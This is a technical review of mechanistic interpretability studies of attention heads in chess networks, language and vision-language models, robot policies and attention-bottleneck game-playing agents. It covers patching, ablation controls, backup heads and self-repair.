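The chess engine Leela combines a network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search. It takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move. They wanted to know whether the network looks ahead, meaning that it represents later moves internally and uses them to choose the first move.

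In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The target squares of the first and third moves are thus g6 and h4. If Leela looks ahead, the network should contain information about the rook's move when it scores the knight's move. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would be in the vector of h4, because Leela scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends.

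They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the solution, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve it. They also discarded puzzles where Leela gave any of these moves less than 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

Patching also needs an altered board for each puzzle. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They kept those that lowered Leela's probability for the right move to under 10% but hardly affected the weak network. The alteration thus spoils the winning move for a reason that the weak network misses. (Leela normally receives earlier positions of the game as well, which an altered board does not have, so they first fine-tuned the network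 to do without them.)

Effects are measured as changes in the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the vector of the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, averaged 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the most damaging of 61 squares in each puzzle, chosen after the effects were measured.

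The altered square matters most in the early layers, where it is the only difference between the two boards. The third move's target square matters most in the middle layers, and the first move's target square matters most in the last layers, which are used to compute Leela's move. So information about the third move apparently travels from its target square to the first move's target square, and attention is the only part of the network's main body that moves information between squares.

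### One link out of 1.5 million

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn to find out which one moves this information. Head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In its attention map, the first move's target often attends strongly to the third move's target. In the example, the head moves information from h4 to g6. The weight from the first target to the third was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights in 29.8% of puzzles, whereas a weight picked at random would be the largest in 0.02%.

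They then set this one weight to zero. The log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect, so it is hard to attribute the drop to disturbing the head in general.

In most puzzles, however, the link was not the head's largest, and in most puzzles cutting it lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. The link is therefore one important route for this information, but Leela can often find the move without it.

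Jenner and colleagues also trained a small classifier to pick out the third move's target, given the first move's target. They modeled it on the attention score, which compares a query from one square with a key from another. The classifier was right 92% of the time with Leela's vectors after layer 12 and 15% of the time with vectors from an untrained copy of the network. A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so this result supports the look-ahead claim mainly in combination with the cuts.

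### Heads with a fixed pattern

L12H12 has the kind of map people hope to find, since its target changes with the tactics of the position. Many of Leela's other heads have much less interesting maps. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 "knight heads", 27 "bishop heads" and 29 "rook heads", in which each square attends to the squares that piece could reach from it. These make up 78 of the 360 heads and occur throughout the network.

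These maps stay much the same from one board position to the next, although within each map different squares attend to different squares. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) found that most heads in a larger network of the same family follow the movement of one kind of piece, even when no such piece is left on the board. Monroe and colleagues later measured a similar consistency in the geometric part of Maia-3's attention scores. Subtracting each head's average map to look for interesting heads would leave little of these maps.

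Jenner and colleagues suspected that such heads help to work out the consequences of a future move. For example, if the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could pass other squares information about what a rook there would attack. To test this, they zeroed the attention weights from squares to the third move's target, but only in the heads for the type of piece that makes the move. In each of these heads, they kept the link from the rook's current square to h4 so that the network could still represent the move itself.

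In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the same links in the heads for other piece types had little effect, and so did cutting links to a random square.

| | L12H12 | Piece-movement heads |
|---|---|---|
| What the map follows | The tactics of the position | The way a piece moves |
| Weights set to zero | 1 | 1,386 (knight) to 1,827 (rook) |
| Puzzles in which log odds fell by about 1.5 or more | Over 10% | 60% |

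The last row shows that heads with a nearly fixed map can matter a great deal. If the vector for h4 already represents a rook that might land there, a head that always follows rook lines can pass on the consequences without its map changing. The row does not rank the two kinds of head, because the second cut removes over a thousand times as many weights as the first. The test also used only puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, so that the third move had consequences left to work out.

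Alternatively, h4 may just be an important square, perhaps because it is close to the king, and the network may need information about what is on it now. The control with other piece types counts against this, since cutting the bishop heads' links to h4 had little effect. A stricter control would cut the rook heads' links to another square that the same rook could reach but should not go to.

### Which puzzles the result covers

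Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weak network does not. This is a reasonable way to test whether Leela looks ahead at all, but the percentages do not apply to ordinary games, where simple rules of thumb may often be enough.

The selection also favoured one type of tactic. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The share in the original collection was 47%. When the first two moves land on different squares, most effects are weaker, and the comparison for L12H12 is reversed, so zeroing the other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the one link. The head may have a different function in those puzzles.

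Jenner and colleagues also sorted the piece-movement heads by eye, from attention maps of random positions. They could easily have computed a score instead. On an empty board, a rook can reach 14 squares from any square, so uniform attention would put 14/64, or 22%, of its weight on those squares. A head could count as a rook head if it puts, say, three times that much weight on them over a few thousand positions. Sorting by eye seems unlikely to explain the large effect of the cut, because sorting mistakes should have shrunk the difference between piece types.

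In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) followed up on this dependence on puzzle type by labelling each puzzle according to the squares where the pieces land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight example. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by an average of 0.73 in 112 puzzles, more than any other head did in any group of three-move puzzles. In 123 puzzles, no single head stood out.

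Even within the 112 group, the link in L12H12 mattered more when the solution ended in checkmate. In some longer puzzles, another head, L12H17, had a similar role and mattered more when there was no checkmate. A label such as "moves information from the third move to the first" therefore fits L12H12 in one family of positions, while a different head moves much of that information in another.

The pattern also appears for later moves. When the third and fourth moves land on the same square, L12H12 can pass information from the fifth move's target directly to the first move's. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move, but a classifier could identify its target only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network.

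Patching the outputs of two other heads, L11H10 and L11H13, had a clear effect in some puzzles, but cutting their links between the target squares did almost nothing. These results are compatible because patching replaces everything a head passes on, including information from squares the researcher did not think to test. Patching can also change the content of that information when the attention weights stay the same.

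Cruz also looked at about 600 puzzles in which Leela had two strong candidates for the first move. Patching the third move's target in one line of play often made the first move of the other line more likely. One would expect this if the network represents both lines and weighs them against each other, though Cruz leaves open whether it is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A head that responds to the same pattern of captures at several depths seems compatible with either explanation.

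### The right move, found and then dropped

All these tests measure how much a link supports the right move, and Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles in which Leela plays that move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles in which it does not. They read out the move that Leela would choose after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the part of the network that scores moves. In many puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", the right move ranked first after some middle layer but not after the last layer.

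Using selection rules much like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, so the problem is not rare. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. Zeroing the link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of them, as it had in solved puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting that link had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together.

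In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the link reduced the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. That is a large causal effect in log odds, but Leela would not have chosen the move in either case. Someone who saw only the log odds could wrongly conclude that Leela's decision depends on the link, so it is worth also reporting how often a cut changes the agent's top choice.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still the top choice after the final layer's attention step. The feed-forward layer that follows, which processes each square separately, then pushed it out of first place. In those puzzles, even a perfect reading of every attention map would mispredict the network's move.

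Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. They tested the idea by adding a vector in layer 13, just before the final layer. This made Leela respond less to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failure, but weaker evidence that the vector undoes one specific override. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let Leela solve 34.4% of those it had not solved after any layer, where there was no right answer to restore. Leela solved 519 more puzzles in total and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The vector may therefore make Leela's play bolder in general, which suits puzzles full of sacrifices.

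### When one cut is not enough

A small effect from cutting a link does not prove that the network makes little use of it, because another head may supply the same information. Sandmann and colleagues checked this in 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead at work and the right move was on top just before the final layer. They cut links and read out the top choice at that point:

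| Weights set to zero | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| The other 4,095 weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The same link in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

L13H3, in the next layer, seems to act as a partial backup, so cutting only L12H12 would have led to an underestimate of how often the choice depends on the information. Even 44.4% could be too low, since there may be other routes. The controls are above zero because the right move often led by only a small margin at this layer, so even a minor disturbance could displace it.

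Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found an even more spread-out case in BT4, a newer Leela network. They approximated each layer with thousands of simpler components, only a few of which are active at a time. Some are small attention heads that each pass on a single number. In one position they examined, White's queen can give checkmate on h7, supported by a bishop on d3, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.75%.

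Three of the small attention heads, in layers 1, 7 and 8, passed information about the bishop from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues zeroed that link in all three, the probability of checkmate fell to 23.35%, a drop of only 0.28 in log odds. When they then subtracted the output of the three heads at double strength, the probability fell to 0.7%. They take this as a sign that components with similar functions are spread over many layers, so removing a few has little effect.

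That explanation is plausible, but the second experiment doesn't test it very well. Subtracting an output once already removes it, so subtracting it twice leaves the same amount pointing in the opposite direction, which may act as a signal to the later layers that the bishop does not cover h7. A better test would remove more of the similar components, each at normal strength, and check whether the effects add up.

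They also compared an edit of the board with an edit inside the network. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which has no direct role in the checkmate, the probability of checkmate rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. When they instead left the pawn in place and removed, only at g2, a component that detects the player's own pawns, the probability rose to 90.6%. Because the two results are so close, the pawn probably affects the decision through that component, which editing the board alone could not have shown. This evidence comes from a single position, however.

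### The same head at different skill levels

A head's importance can also change with an input that doesn't describe the board. Maia-3, the network that predicts human players' moves, takes the player's rating as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) removed each of Maia-3's 128 heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured the change in the raw score of a given move. The network's learned parameters did not change.

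One set of positions contained knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating rose, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. Head L2H8 had much the same effect at every rating. The effects of L5H2 and L7H12 grew four- to eightfold, until the two accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads. L5H2 attends in the pattern of a knight's moves, so it is another important head with a simple geometric map.

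Litman shows the attention maps only at a rating of 2400, so it is unclear whether the maps change along with the heads' importance. The effects also moved to deeper heads for quiet moves and outright blunders, though by less, so skill at finding forks does not fully explain the shift.

A causal test can lead to the wrong label, as had already happened with head L5H5 in a smaller version of Maia-3. Litman called it a "fork detector" after earlier removal experiments. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026) describes further tests that changed this interpretation, showing that the head mostly lowers the scores of pointless knight moves. Removing a head in positions with forks can show that it matters there, but finding out what else it does requires tests in other positions. The tests of L12H12 have the same gap because they all use tactical puzzles.

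## Checking that an intervention singles out the right heads

As the "fork detector" showed, a drop in performance after removing a head is weak evidence for the head's supposed role, because removing almost any head may do some damage. Other heads may also take over, as L13H3 partly does for L12H12 in Leela, which can make an important head seem unimportant. Forcing a head's attention onto a chosen object may put the network into a state that never occurred in training.

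### Damage to everything

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) ran the usual experiment with better controls. GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads, read four words and then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang removed each head in turn and used half of the examples to pick the five heads whose removal most lowered the log-probability of the right word. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered that log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an effect as the chosen five.

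Removing the five heads that appear to copy words also lowered the log-probability of the right answer to simple sums, by 0.27. The difference between the effects on copying and on sums was larger than for most random sets of heads, though not clearly so (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger repeat (p = 0.27). So these heads matter more than others, but perhaps not for copying in particular. A comparable check on a key-to-lock head in Box-World would measure how much removing the head harms moves that involve no lock, such as walking to a loose key.

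Accuracy can also fail to show an intervention's effect. GPT-2 small got none of the sums right, so its accuracy could not fall. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, so intervening on a head could lower the model's confidence a good deal without changing an answer. Similarly, an agent that wins every easy level may keep winning after an intervention, so its action probabilities are more informative than its win rate.

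Huang also found existing code that mistakenly zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed all the heads together. The effects measured this way had almost no correlation with the correct ones (r = 0.06), and the top five heads under the two measurements did not overlap.

### Twelve ways to pick the heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested such controls on a much larger scale. They studied vision-language models, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B, and not agents. A comparable test on relational agents has yet to appear, but researchers pick heads in agents in much the same way, by attention mass on the right object. The score of a head is

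score = average over examples of (1/|Q|) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ, with i in Q and j in T

Here T is the set of image patches that show the target, and Q is the set of attending tokens whose rows the researcher reads. Kadir and Sonntag varied three choices:

- **The rows.** They read the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer.
- **The question.** It referred to a picture by position, as in "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?", or by content, as in "Find the truck."
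- **The images.** They were strips of comic panels or strips of photos.

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 scores. Kadir and Sonntag took the 100 heads with the highest values on each score, about 9% of the model's heads, and compared the 12 sets.

| What changed | Heads shared by the two top-100 sets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but different halves of the data | | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 (median) | 78–91 |
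| Question | 55 (median) | 35–79 |
| Rows | 49 (median) | 36–79 |

Two random sets of 100 heads would share only about nine, so all these sets are related. But changing the rows replaces half of the heads, and the first line of the table shows that sampling noise isn't the reason. In Box-World, reading the keys' rows might likewise pick out different heads than reading the player's row in the same agent.

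### Necessity and steerability

Kadir and Sonntag then ran two tests on all 12 sets. Both tests use four-option questions, and P(c) is the probability of the correct letter after the probabilities of the four letters are rescaled to sum to 1.

To measure necessity, they masked the set's attention to the whole image. They did this once with a photo that shows the answer and once with an unrelated photo:

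necessity = drop in P(c) with the matching photo − drop in P(c) with the unrelated photo

For one set, P(c) fell from 0.995 to 0.883 with the matching photo and rose from 0.217 to 0.230 with the unrelated one. The set's necessity is therefore 0.112 + 0.013 = 0.125.

To measure steerability, they showed four photos in a 2×2 grid, one for each option. They added 10,000 to the set's attention scores for the patches of one photo and subtracted 10,000 for all other patches, before the softmax. With d for a wrong option,

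steerability = average of P(c | attention forced to c's photo) − P(c | attention forced to d's photo)

A value of 1 would mean complete control over the answer, and 0 means the direction makes no difference. A negative value means forcing attention to a photo makes its option less likely. The two measures can disagree because all other heads still see the whole grid during steering, so a set of heads that the model needs may be unable to change the answer on its own.

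These are the results for the sets found with questions such as "Find the truck":

| Images | Rows | Necessity | Steerability | Steerability of random sets (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comics | Question | 0.116 | 0.173 | −0.086 |
| Photos | Question | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Comics | Last token | 0.002 | −0.303 | 0.303 |
| Photos | Last token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |

### The model needs two of the sets

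Each random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set it was compared with. Across 250 random sets, necessity averaged almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.007. The two question-row sets in the table are 17 and 19 standard deviations above that average, partly because the random sets vary so little. The effect itself is moderate, since the model still gives the right letter a probability of 0.88 when these heads can't attend to the image.

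Matching by layer alone might not be enough, because the chosen heads give the image three to six times as much attention as the random ones, so masking them removes more of that attention. But random sets with similar attention to the image did not score any higher, and the 100 heads with the most attention to the image had a necessity of −0.002. The second result is especially convincing because it shows that the model can lose a lot of attention to the image and still get the answer.

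The subtraction in the formula controls for general damage less well than it seems to. With an unrelated photo the model is already guessing, so general damage could not lower P(c) much further. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also masked sets chosen to cause general damage, such as three whole layers or 400 random heads, and none scored above 0.025. They also replaced the unrelated photo with a question that the model can answer from the text alone. The photo-based set still scored 0.112, compared with at most 0.010 for the damaging sets.

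Masking the photo-based set of heads only in the rows of the question and the answer options had as much effect as masking it everywhere, while masking it only in the last row had no effect. So these heads seem to move information from the image to the words of the question, which would explain why heads chosen by the last token's row matter so little. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, a last-token set was as necessary as the others.

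### No set steers better than random

None of the 12 sets steered the answer better than its random counterparts. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a set that scores 0.15 could look excellent or useless depending on which random set it is compared with. A comparison with one random set is therefore weak evidence, but two earlier studies had used it. One introduced "gaze heads" and validated them by steering, and the other introduced "visual retrieval heads" and validated them by masking.

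Steering this strong may also be a poor test. Adding 10,000 to a score forces all of a head's weight onto one photo in every row that can attend to it, leaving none for text or a sink. In a small trial, Kadir and Sonntag added only 3, which multiplies a weight by about 20 before rescaling. The two most necessary sets then scored 0.87 and 0.79, against averages of −0.10 and 0.20 for random sets. When they added 10, the scores fell to 0.32 and 0.40. The trial used only five random sets for each chosen one, but it suggests these heads can steer the answer and that extreme steering hides this effect.

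### What to report

Kadir and Sonntag say that anyone who claims to have found a model's visual heads should state the rows, question and images behind the score. They also recommend four checks:

1. Compare the heads with many random sets, matched by layer and by attention to the image, and report the rank. If b of R random sets score at least as high as the chosen set, then p = (b + 1)/(R + 1).
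2. For a claim of necessity, also test sets chosen to do general damage.
3. Check that the model can't answer without the evidence. On one set of mathematics questions, Qwen3-VL-8B got 85% right with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one.
4. Vary the number of heads.

The first check is hard to apply to a single head in a small agent. The Generals.io agent has eight heads per layer, so the head that seems to follow the hidden general has only seven replacements from its own layer. Even if it ranks first among the eight, p is 1/8. Comparing it with all 55 other heads can lower p to 1/56, but the heads are then no longer matched by layer.

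A large set of chosen heads can also leave too few others in the same layers to serve as a control. *Thought Anchors* (2025) removed up to 512 heads from a language model that reasons step by step, and compared this with removing an equal number of control heads from the same layers. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were in the chosen set, so the control had to include some of them too.

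### When other heads take over

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes an early finding that most of the 144 heads in the language model BERT contributed little when researchers removed them one at a time. Those heads may still be useful. In Qwen3-VL-8B, removing random groups of 9 to 29 heads drawn from the necessary sets had no measurable effect, although removing the full sets did. The remaining heads may have supplied the same information.

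The best-known example is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", with a score 2.57 higher than that of "John". Three heads copy the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing these three heads changes the lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

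Backup heads are easy to miss because removing one of them alone may do nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore remove every other head twice, once from the intact network and once after removing a set S of main heads:

growth = effect of removing the head after S − effect of removing the head alone

This growth separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. The control used 16 groups of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random groups as the best matches to the main heads in damage, change in output and depth. With these groups as S, the AUC was only 0.40, so the backups make up for the loss of particular heads rather than for damage in general.

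Part of the compensation needs no backup at all. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = change in the output score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later heads of several models. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot from word to word, but sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalization. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector it adds to, and normalization then scales up everything else in that vector. The Box-World agent of Zambaldi and colleagues also uses layer normalization, so removing one of its heads could have the same effect.

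Other components compensate by doing less. In the "Mary" example, two heads normally lower the score of a name that the main heads have copied. Without the main heads, these two have less to suppress, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair to them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair works this way. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed these neurons step by step, from their normal values (λ = 1) through a neutral midpoint (λ = 0) to the values for the opposite statement (λ = −1). For each of 81 later components, they fitted its support for the verdict, E, with a straight line:

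E(λ) = own + γλ

Sixty-eight components had a clear slope, and lines fitted to three steps predicted the steps in between fairly well, whereas a backup that switches on would stay flat at first and then rise. In 52 of the 68, the slope was negative, meaning that the component opposed the neurons' signal in the intact model and opposed it less as the signal weakened.

The ratio of 52 to 16 means little, because Ahmad and colleagues had selected components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The method is still useful, because removing a head tests only one level of its signal, whereas weakening the signal in steps would show whether another head becomes active or had been opposing it all along.

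Removing entities has the same problem. The vision-language model InternVL-3.5 receives each image as a small overview and several close-ups. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced the patches of an object with an average patch and asked the model where the object was. Accuracy, initially 72.6%, fell by 9.7 points when they replaced the patches only in the close-ups, by 36.4 only in the overview, and by 61.4 in both. Replacing a random 16% of all patches, a larger share than the object covered, lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points. In Box-World, a lock can appear in nine cells, so blanking only the central one could lead to a similar underestimate of the lock's effect.

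### Cutting a robot off from words or images

Shi and colleagues masked much larger groups of links in the robot policies π0.5 and OpenVLA. They blocked attention from the action tokens to the text or the images in every layer. In π0.5, they also blocked attention between text and images, which happens before the policy computes its actions. The table shows π0.5's success rates in four groups of tasks, each measured over 200 episodes.

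| Blocked attention in π0.5 | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Actions to text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Actions to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between text and images | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| Between text and images, and actions to text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

π0.5 can do almost nothing when its actions cannot attend to the images. OpenVLA depends more on text: it failed every task when its actions could not attend to the text, but still completed up to 44% of a group without attention to the images.

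As a control, Shi and colleagues applied the same kind of mask to tokens that should matter less. Blocking only the words of the instruction lowered π0.5's performance by an average of 1.3 points, compared with 95.9 for the images. Blocking a line break lowered OpenVLA's performance by 0.4 points, compared with 70.5 for the prompt. So masking probably doesn't always break these policies, although the controls also cut far fewer links. Blocking equal numbers of random image patches would be a stricter test.

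On the Goal tasks, blocking attention from actions to text made no difference, but blocking attention between text and images lowered success to 11.5%. This supports the suggestion in *VLA Knows Its Limits* that the image vectors already carry most of the instruction. A map of the attention from actions to text would not show the instruction reaching the actions through the image vectors.

The long tasks show that blocking a single attention pathway can give misleading results. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention between text and images, the success rate was 0%, but when they also blocked attention from actions to text, it rose to 71.5%. The second block cannot have restored missing information. Most likely, the first block produced text vectors unlike any from training, and these disrupted the actions until the second block removed their influence. The 0% is therefore poor evidence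 that π0.5 needs the exchange between text and images for these tasks, since it can apparently complete most of them from the scene alone.

### A shortcut that works for one robot

Activation patching requires a separate run of the network for every value it replaces. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates all the effects from two runs and one gradient computation:

effect ≈ (a_original − a_altered) · gradient of the outcome with respect to a

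Here a is an internal vector, and the gradient comes from the run on the altered input. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared the two methods in π0.5 and another robot policy, GR00T N1.7. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text, and measured how patching each layer changed the error in the predicted movement. The correlation between the fast approximation and actual patching was 0.946 for GR00T but 0.089 for π0.5, so the approximation was practically useless for π0.5.

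The approximation assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the vector. That fails for a unit like the earlier max(0, 50x − 3), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.08. Its gradient is zero at x = 0, so the approximation predicts no change. In several layers of π0.5, the approximation gave effects near zero for instructions with swapped directions, while patching gave strongly negative ones. Leaving those instructions out raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't fully explain the low correlation.

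It is unclear why the method works for one policy and not the other. Both were trained with similar methods for generating movements, though they pass language to the actions through different kinds of attention layers. Wulff and Cangelosi also found negative effects in some late layers of both policies. They suggest self-repair as a possible cause but did not test this.

Anyone using attribution patching should therefore first compare it with actual patching on a sample of layers or heads from the same network. The shortcut is hardly needed for a small agent. For example, patching every head of the Generals.io agent takes only 56 extra runs per pair of game states.

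## Agents designed so that attention limits what they can use

In ordinary networks, an object can affect the action by routes that bypass attention, so researchers have to intervene to find out whether a link in an attention map matters. Some designers have tried to remove those routes. In their agents, the part that chooses the action gets information about the current scene only through attention, so a region with no weight cannot contribute directly. This should make low weight better evidence that a region went unused than it is in Box-World or Leela. The design does less to show that a region with high weight was used, because an agent can receive information without using it.

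### Four queries per frame

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built an Atari agent of this kind in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. A convolutional network with its own memory turns each frame into a grid of 27×20 = 540 positions. Each position has a key vector and a value vector, both of which include numbers that encode its location on the screen. A second recurrent network, which chooses the actions, sends four queries to this grid. It computes the queries from its state at the previous step, so they depend on the game so far but not on the current frame. Each query produces 540 weights, one per position, and a weighted average of the value vectors. The four averages contain 736 numbers in total, compared with 99,360 in the grid's value vectors.

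The agent's memory directs the attention here, so the maps show what the agent looks up but not which objects it relates to each other. The bottleneck did not hurt performance overall. Across 57 games, the agent's median score was 407% of human level, compared with 285% for the better of two agents without the bottleneck.

Mott and colleagues laid the attention maps over the game frames and looked for recurring patterns. Heads often attended to the player, enemies and the score. In Ms Pacman and Alien, attention ran along the corridors ahead of the player, and the path changed when a ghost was on it. In Space Invaders, attention stayed on spots to either side of the player's ship, and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed one of them. Mott and colleagues call these spots "trip-wires".

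They also separated each attention score into a part that depends on content and a part that depends on location, much as one can in Chessformer. In the racing game Enduro, one head's attention depended mainly on content, and another head attended mainly to the area in front of the player's car.

To test whether the agent responds to what it attends to, the researchers pasted an extra fish into the picture in Seaquest, at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish was only in the picture, not in the game itself, and the agent turned back and fired again. This test is more informative than it would be with an ordinary network, because the action network receives information about the screen only through the four averages. Information about the fish must therefore have come through at least one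 of them, but it may have come from positions other than those showing the fish.

A second test blurred one spot of the frame at a time and measured the effect on the action probabilities and the value estimate. In the Ms Pacman example, the sensitive spots matched the attention maps well. One head matched the spots that affected the action, and another matched those that affected the value. This is an independent check on the maps, but it would miss many trip-wires, because blurring an empty spot changes almost nothing in the picture, even if the agent relies on that spot being empty.

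### Soft weights and hard selection

Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero. Suppose one of the 540 positions gets a weight of 0.5 and the other 539 share the rest equally. Each of those 539 gets about 0.0009 and looks black on the map, but together they have half of the weight in the average.

Mott and colleagues therefore set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero, rescaled the others and let the agent play. They report no loss of performance, with scores of 88 ± 11% of the original in Breakout, 89 ± 13% in Ms Pacman, 98 ± 12% in Space Invaders and 116 ± 29% in Seaquest. So the agent does not need the faint weights for most of its play, but a loss of 10–20% in Breakout and Ms Pacman would fit these figures as well as no loss.

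Hard selection keeps only the inputs that get the most attention and discards the rest. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) built an agent that cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches and computes one table of attention weights between them. The sum of each column gives a patch's total "votes". The agent sends only the positions of the ten patches with the most votes, 20 numbers in all, to a small recurrent controller. Selecting the top ten gives no usable gradient, so they trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants and builds on the best.

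The agent has only 3,667 parameters, but it averaged 914 points in a car-racing game that counts as solved at 900. It also played well when the picture was changed in ways it had never seen in training. With black bars at the sides of the screen, it still scored 900, while a standard convolutional agent fell from 865 to 615. But when Tang and colleagues drew a fake lane next to the real one, the agent attended to the fake lane and drove on it.

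### Heads queried by the goal and heads with fixed queries

Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, separated goal-related attention from other attention before training. Their agent controls a simulated robot arm that pushes pucks to target positions. A separate network turns the camera image into one vector per object, including the arm. Another vector represents the current goal by describing one puck and where it should go.

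One set of heads computes its query from the goal. Another uses fixed queries, which are learned in training and don't depend on the goal or the scene. The agent has both sets because the arm's state always matters, while the relevant puck depends on the goal. Each set has its own query, key and value matrices. With two pucks, the agent had one head of each kind and three fixed queries.

For any given scene, this design guarantees that the fixed-query head has the same weights under every goal. It does not guarantee that attention is generic in the other senses. The objects' keys still depend on the scene, so a head whose fixed query matches objects near the edge of the table would attend to different pucks in different scenes. The goal-queried head does not have to follow the goal, since it could learn to attend to the arm every time. The final network also receives the goal directly, along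 with the heads' outputs, so changing the goal can change the action even if every attention weight stays the same.

Agents with both kinds of head performed best, and removing the goal-queried heads hurt performance more than removing the fixed ones. Performance was measured by how close the pucks ended up to their targets, so the comparison is evidence that the goal helps steer attention, but not that each head attends to the expected objects. Changing the goal in a fixed scene and recording both sets of attention weights would test whether each head does.

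Mott and colleagues also trained a version of their agent with fixed queries on seven games. They report that it did worse on six, though the final scores support this for only five. In Ms Pacman, for example, it reached 198% of human level, compared with 414% for the original design. The two versions tied on Enduro at 275%. In Seaquest, the fixed-query version did far better, at 1,436% against 28%, which they attribute to the regular positions of the enemies. However, the original design had scored 547% on Seaquest in their main results, so that game is a poor basis for comparison.

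Robot policies now use both approaches. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) pools image patches with a single learned query. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026) computes its query from the task and the robot's state, then uses the attended regions to mask or crop the images for other policies.

### Learning which links to cut

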